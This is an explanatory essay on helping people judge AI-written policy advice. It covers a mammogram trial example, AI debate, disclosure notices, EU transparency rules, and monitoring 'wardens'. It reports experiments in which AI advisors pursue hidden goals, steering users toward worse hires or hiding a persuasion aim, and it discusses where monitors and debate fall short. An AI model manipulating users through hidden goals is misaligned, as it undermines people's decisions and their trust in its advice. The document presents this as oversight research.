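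A fact-checker would approve both. The 44% comes from the trial's interim results, and the other figures come from its full results. "Almost one cancer in five" is also correct, since 100% minus 80.5% is 19.5%.

The memo in favour leaves out that the 12% fall was not statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced a difference of that size even if AI had no effect. The memo against leaves out the reduced workload and the fact that screening without AI missed more than one cancer in four, which is worse than the "almost one in five" missed with AI. A minister may also read "did not significantly reduce" as "did not reduce", although the number did fall and the trial just couldn't rule out chance as the reason.

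An evaluator would get a much fairer picture by asking both advisers what they had left out, but she would still need to ask what the extra cancers were. Neither memo helps with this, though she can partly work it out by combining the published percentages.

Suppose there were 1,000 cancers in the group screened without AI. Screening detected 738 of them, and doctors diagnosed the other 262 before the next screening. If the group screened with AI was the same size and had 12% fewer of these later diagnoses, it had about 231. Those were 19.5% of all its cancers, so the number that screening detected, S, satisfies

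$$\frac{S}{S+231}\approx 0.805$$

which gives an S of about 950. For every 1,000 cancers in the group without AI, then, screening with AI detected about 210 more cancers, while only about 30 fewer turned up before the next screening.

Some of the other 180 or so were probably cancers that a later screening would have found. Finding them sooner may allow gentler treatment or save lives. But some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. The percentages in the memos can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind. Following the women through later screenings would help, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up the next time.

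The minister would also need to ask how her own country reads mammograms. The Swedish trial compared AI support with having two radiologists read each scan. A country that uses one radiologist has fewer readings to cut, so it can't assume its workload would fall by 44%. If her country already has a long wait for biopsies, finding more suspected cancers might lengthen it unless hospitals also hire more staff.

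Neither adviser has stated anything false by leaving these questions out, so rereading the memos more carefully and looking up every number wouldn't be enough to catch the omissions. To think of the questions, an evaluator has to know something about screening or ask someone who does.

### What a science-only AI could supply

Much of the missing information is scientific. A science-only AI could calculate how many extra cancers screening detected, estimate how likely it is that the 12% fall was real, and design a follow-up to measure overdiagnosis. A program that reads mammograms is close to science-only, since it can learn from scans and later diagnoses without learning to persuade a minister. Other researchers could check its accuracy on scans from women whose diagnoses they already know.

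But a national programme also depends on how people react to the AI. Some women might skip screening if they heard that a computer would help read their scans, while others might find this reassuring. A tired radiologist might agree with the AI too readily. Predicting such reactions takes knowledge of people, which could come from a human-facing AI, from staff who have run screening programmes, or from asking the women and radiologists.

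The choice also involves values. Some women would accept a higher risk of unnecessary treatment for a better chance of catching a dangerous cancer early, and others wouldn't. A science-only AI might estimate the risk and the benefit, but it couldn't decide for these women how to balance the two.

An adviser explaining the results to the minister may know that she confuses "not statistically significant" with "no effect". The adviser can add a sentence to prevent the mistake, or leave that sentence out to get her to reject the programme. Taking the figures from a science-only AI would make it harder for an adviser to invent results, but whoever writes the memo would still choose which figures the minister sees.

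## Ways to help the evaluator of a policy draft

A minister who received both mammogram memos would be better informed than one who received either alone, because each includes something the other leaves out. Asking for the opposing case is an old way to help an evaluator, and AI has made that case very easy to produce.

### When an evaluator can rely on interested parties

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can get all the relevant information from people who want to influence her. They assumed the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them.

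A minister can sometimes learn the facts from a single biased adviser if she assumes the worst about anything missing. Suppose the adviser wants her to approve a screening programme, and has a trial that found a false alarm rate of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%. If she took silence to mean an average rate of 3%, an adviser whose trial found 1% or 2% would show her the figure. Silence would then mean at least 3%, so an adviser with 3% would do better to show it too. The same reasoning applies to 4%, so only an adviser with 5% has no reason to reveal the figure. If the minister takes silence to mean 5%, she therefore learns the rate whether or not the adviser reports it.

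But she has to know that the trial measured false alarms, and she has to know what the adviser wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that when a decision-maker is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition between advisers isn't generally enough to bring out everything relevant. It can be enough if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, since a fact that hurts one side then helps the other. In some other cases she needs both competing advisers and a good deal of scepticism. Later theory is also mixed, and *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites models in which competition increases disclosure and others in which it reduces it.

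Advisers with opposed interests will also raise only the points that at least one of them has thought of. Neither mammogram memo mentioned overdiagnosis, although raising it would have helped the adviser who opposed the programme. If an office asks the same AI to write both memos, they may well leave out the same points.

### Debate between AIs

Researchers in scalable oversight develop methods that help people check work they couldn't judge unaided. They have turned this kind of competition into a procedure called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive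 Proof* (2026), someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is essentially in the judge's position in consultancy.

Some of debate's early successes came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. With this set-up, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But policy disputes rarely depend on one hidden passage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that without a hidden text, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting judges answer alone.

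Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried debate on a politically charged subject in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, while in others one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

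| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's advantage among the sceptics was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The single adviser did the most damage when arguing against judges who were right. These judges kept their correct answer only 49% of the time.

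Carro and colleagues ran newer experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A single adviser did not improve accuracy.

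Voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't help. A ministry could easily copy this by having several officials read a debate and write down their verdicts before they talk.

The same debates helped AI judges much less reliably. Among the models that Carro and colleagues tested without giving them a prior belief, the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the others showed no clear gain, and one small model got much worse.

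These comparisons may make debate look more helpful than it is. The single adviser was wrong about half the time because the researchers chose its side, and a good AI that picks its own answer to a factual question is usually right more often than that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose its own answer.

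### Shared blind spots and questions without an agreed answer

Debate can expose a mistake only if one of the debaters notices it. If two AIs argue about the overnight library and both assume that the shelters' records include everyone who sleeps outdoors, neither will mention the man who stayed away from the shelters because of his dog.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more cooperative method than ordinary debate. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the exact point their disagreement depends on, and either may switch to the other's answer. On very hard exam questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

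If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, her accuracy is roughly

$$A = T + qD$$

Here T is the share of disputes in which both advisers end up with the right answer, D is the share that stay unresolved, and q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer in 55, agreeing on the wrong answer in 15, and still disagreeing in 30. A judge who is right about 60% of unresolved disputes gets 55 + 18 = 73 right. In an ordinary debate, all 100 would stay unresolved, and she would get 60 right.

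But she also gets 15 answers wrong without warning, because the advisers agree after examining each other's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assumed that the advisers were generally honest, and they studied only disputes in which at least one adviser started with the right answer. If both advisers start with the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to examine.

Adding more AIs helps less than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among copies of the same AI judge. The correlations were about 0.7 for one family of models and 0.95 for another, where 0 would mean independent errors. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth about

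$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, nine judges are worth about 1.4. Panels that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Debate may also help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the overseen AI grew stronger.

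All the human experiments scored judges against a known answer. There is no known answer to whether £180,000 would do more good in the library or on the roads. A debate could still help the councillors by making sure they hear about injured cyclists. But if it changes their minds, nobody can score whether their new decision is better.

Debate therefore narrows the gap between checking policy work and checking scientific work mainly for a memo's factual claims. It may help scientists at least as much, because two debaters who disagree about a chemical reaction can propose an experiment to settle the question.

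### Telling readers what the AI is trying to do

A reader can also be more careful if she knows an AI's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice they saw differed.

| Notice | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
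|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said so, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

The fuller notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, the method it would use, and its instruction to hide its goal. People who saw it reported arguing back more and thought less of the campaign's methods. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered, and people might start ignoring such notices if they saw them every day.

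It also isn't clear that the notice improved anyone's judgement. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and when Hackenburg and colleagues used the same approach, most of the claims they checked were accurate. Some people who saw the notice may therefore have discounted good evidence along with bad. If a health ministry with a sound vaccination plan is open about its aims, its case might be only half as persuasive.

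Disclosure also fails if whoever runs the AI misreports its purpose. A bus company could falsely describe its chatbot as a neutral travel adviser, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be legally binding and open to audit. Even an honest office can report only the instructions it gave, and it may not know if training has taught the model to flatter its readers.

EU law mostly requires a label like the one that made no difference. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI agent that acts for someone else must also identify that person or organisation, according to Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?*. The name gives readers a clue to the agent's purpose, but Article 50 doesn't require the provider to state the purpose or show the instructions.

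The European Commission presents these rules as a way to reduce deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them.

Article 50 also covers some written policy work. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must generally disclose that AI generated it. But Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) points out that the Act exempts some text that has had human review or editorial control. Many government reports would probably qualify, and the rule doesn't cover unpublished private briefings.

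Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a different EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors and explain any targeting based on personal data. An office could go further on its own by attaching the AI's full instructions to every draft. If a minister sees that an official asked the AI for the strongest case for a ten-day deadline, she will know she is reading advocacy.

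### AI assistants for the evaluator

The evaluator could also use her own AI. Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version of this with 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the answers were usually but not always correct. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which the same model had written to help people check its answer.

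The list did not improve accuracy overall. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have done about as well without the 16 hours of research.

People also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated finding nothing against it as confirmation. The research still helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong. But experts who looked at the lists for questions the AI had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

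In a smaller experiment, people who could chat with an AI before answering were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. When they also saw a short AI-written argument for each possible answer, they were right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They suggest that, on factual questions, people may have used their own answer when they knew it and trusted the AI when they didn't. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone having to catch the AI's mistakes, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything its evaluator does.

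The models were old and the methods were simple, and the researchers say their results don't rule out better ones. A current model would probably suggest better questions. It would also be right more often, which could make people even less inclined to look for its mistakes.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had more success with a second AI, called a warden, that watches a conversation and privately alerts the user to signs of manipulation. It can't block or rewrite anything. They asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help:

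- which of two candidates to hire
- how much access to their files to give a coding assistant
- which business strategy to present to a board
- which fund to invest in

For two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched. When AIs simulated the users, weak wardens did almost as well as strong ones, so an evaluator may not need an assistant as capable as the AI that advises her.

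The warden probably helped more than the lists of questions because its users already had the facts they needed, such as the two candidates' profiles, and only had to look at them again. The freelancers had to learn enough contract law in 20 minutes to see why a plausible answer was wrong. A minister reading about an unfamiliar subject often has the same problem.

False alarms are the main drawback. When the AI was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the researchers considered right. Suppose an official has 1,000 such conversations and the AI has a hidden goal in 50. At these rates, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. It would prevent more bad decisions than it spoiled good ones only if the AI had a hidden goal in at least one conversation in five. A warden may still be worthwhile if manipulation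 leads to much more serious mistakes than false alarms do. Some false alarms also did little harm. For example, people who refused to give the coding assistant a whole folder usually offered it particular files instead.

The warden was least effective in the hiring task, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance. It too often misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Policy memos are full of such comparisons, so a minister's warden might make the same error.

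### Making the memo easier to check

An office can also require memos to follow a format that is easier to check. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for AI drafts, so the case for it is based mostly on what is known about persuasion and forecasting.

A length limit would remove much of the advantage an AI gets from writing more, since an AI held to roughly human length and speed only tied with coached debaters. A limit on the number of factual claims might work better than a word limit, because an office could set it at the number its staff can check. But a short memo leaves more out. The two mammogram memos were a few sentences long, and both misled by omission. An office with a strict limit should probably reserve part of the space for the best case against the recommendation.

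The office could also require advisers to separate facts, predictions and values. The library memo might come with a table like this:

| Claim | Kind | What the adviser must attach | Who can judge it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters turned people away on 41 nights | Fact | The logs, and figures from nearby shelters | A clerk, before the vote |
| Opening the library will cost £180,000 | Prediction | Quotes for staff and heating | The finance office, from the monthly bills |
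| The number of nights will fall by half | Prediction | A probability, and results from other towns | Analysts, after the winter |
| A night outdoors does more harm than a pothole | Value judgement | Last year's road injury figures | Councillors and residents, before the vote |

Separating the claims makes a councillor less likely to treat the confirmed 41 nights as support for the predicted halving, but the adviser still chooses which facts go in the table.

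Some predictions can be checked early enough to be useful. The adviser might give a probability that at least 20 people a night will use the library in December. The council could check the attendance by New Year, with most of the money still unspent. The council should choose the question itself, or the adviser may pick one that is easy to get right.

To discourage exaggeration, the council could keep a record of the adviser's Brier scores. This score is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the adviser really thinks the chance is 40%. If the adviser reports this honestly, the expected penalty is

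$$0.4\times(0.4-1)^2+0.6\times(0.4-0)^2=0.24$$

If the adviser writes 90% to win the vote, the expected penalty rises to 0.49. An adviser who wants a good record therefore does best by being honest. A campaigner who needs to win only this vote might accept the penalty.

Finally, the council could adopt the policy as a pilot, approving only December and writing down in advance what result would lead it to stop. Acting on a bad memo would then cost about a third as much. This brings policy closer to science, where people can usually abandon a failed idea with little loss. But few councillors would vote to close a shelter in mid-January because it had missed a target, and a pension reform can't be tried for a month.

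### AI that persuades better for the truth

Ideally, an AI would persuade people only when it was right. In the Forethought essay on using AI to improve what people know, Lukas Finnveden proposes aiming for asymmetric persuasion, which means making AI better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Telling the AI to use only truthful arguments had this effect in the conspiracy theory experiments.

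Finnveden points out that developers can more easily measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Finnveden suggests running experiments to find out which kinds of argument, and which ways of breaking a question into parts, lead people to the truth.

Another suggestion is to test whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related topics with an AI. A ministry could adapt this by giving officials a short quiz before and after they read a briefing. If they did worse afterwards, the briefing would have misled them, even if every sentence was accurate. The quiz could catch a misleading selection of facts if its writer thought to ask about what the briefing left out.

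All of this depends on having answers to score against. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects automated research to make powerful truth-finding tools much quicker to build. It is fairly optimistic about forecasting tools, because forecasts eventually resolve. It raises more concerns about conceptual work, because people are poor at judging whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. Much policy advice involves conceptual work.

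Forethought also worries that people will depend on whichever tools they trust early on, including tools that recommend themselves and disparage their rivals. The article recommends tools that outsiders can audit. A ministry that uses an AI to review its memos could keep the AI's instructions, warnings and forecasts on file, so critics can later check whether the AI deserved the ministry's trust.
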